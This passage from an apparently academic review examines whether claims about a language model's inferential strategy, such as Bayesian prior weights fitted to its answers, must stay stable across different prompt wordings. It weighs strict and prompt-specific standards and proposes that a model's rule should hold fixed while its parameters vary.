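A researcher could first test the program on games played under several new prompt wordings without changing its parameters. If it predicted these games as well as the old ones, both the strategy and its parameters would have carried over. If it did so only after she refitted the parameters, their values would depend on the prompt. If refitting didn't help but a new search found a program that predicted well, the prompts would probably be selecting different strategies.

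Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses and don't claim to have found the actual mechanisms. They suggest that later work could look for the same components inside language models.

### Does a strategy have to survive a new prompt?

Researchers disagree about how much consistency a claim about strategy requires. Some hold that a strategy should stay the same when only the wording changes. The studies of hidden states and interactions both start from this idea, and Kunievsky and Evans built it into their definition of a world model. The main argument for it is that claims about strategy are used to predict behaviour in new situations. If we say that a language model relies on its prior for a fifth of each estimate, and swapping in a synonym raises this to two-fifths, our claim did not predict the model's behaviour. Also, if one prompt is enough to support a claim, a researcher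 can keep trying prompts until one gives the result she wants.

Taken literally, though, this standard is very demanding. Liu and Chu acknowledge that they implicitly expect all the next-token logits to stay the same in their analysis, and call this a significant challenge for language models. People might not meet a comparable standard either, since their learning rates differ so much between tasks.

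The opposing view is that a finding about one prompt is valid as long as the researcher says which prompt it was. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) takes this approach. It specifies in advance a set of presentation rules for turning evidence into prompts, and measures the probabilities of the replies. It explicitly excludes training and internal representations from its scope. Wang and colleagues take a similar position in practice. They fit one set of parameters to each language model because they regard all the games it plays without personas as the behaviour of a single player.

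Limited claims can also be useful. A company that runs an assistant with one fixed system prompt needs to know how the assistant behaves under that prompt, and may not care how it behaves under others. But users write their own messages, so the company would still need to know that the parameter stays stable when the rest of the text changes.

The fixed-rule example suggests a better standard than either extreme: the rule should stay the same across prompts, but its parameters may change. This makes the claim testable. A rule that predicts 40 prior weights from two numbers, 0.1 and 0.5, and a separate measure of how noisy the stimulus seems could easily have been wrong, whereas fitting a different prior weight to each of the 40 prompts would match any results and predict nothing about the next prompt.

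A researcher who has tested only one prompt can still report that the answers under that prompt follow the static Bayesian observer with a prior weight of 0.2. She should check that this holds for new runs and for markers she didn't use in the fit. To claim that the language model itself gives its prior a weight of 0.2, she needs to test other prompts, because that claim covers them too.
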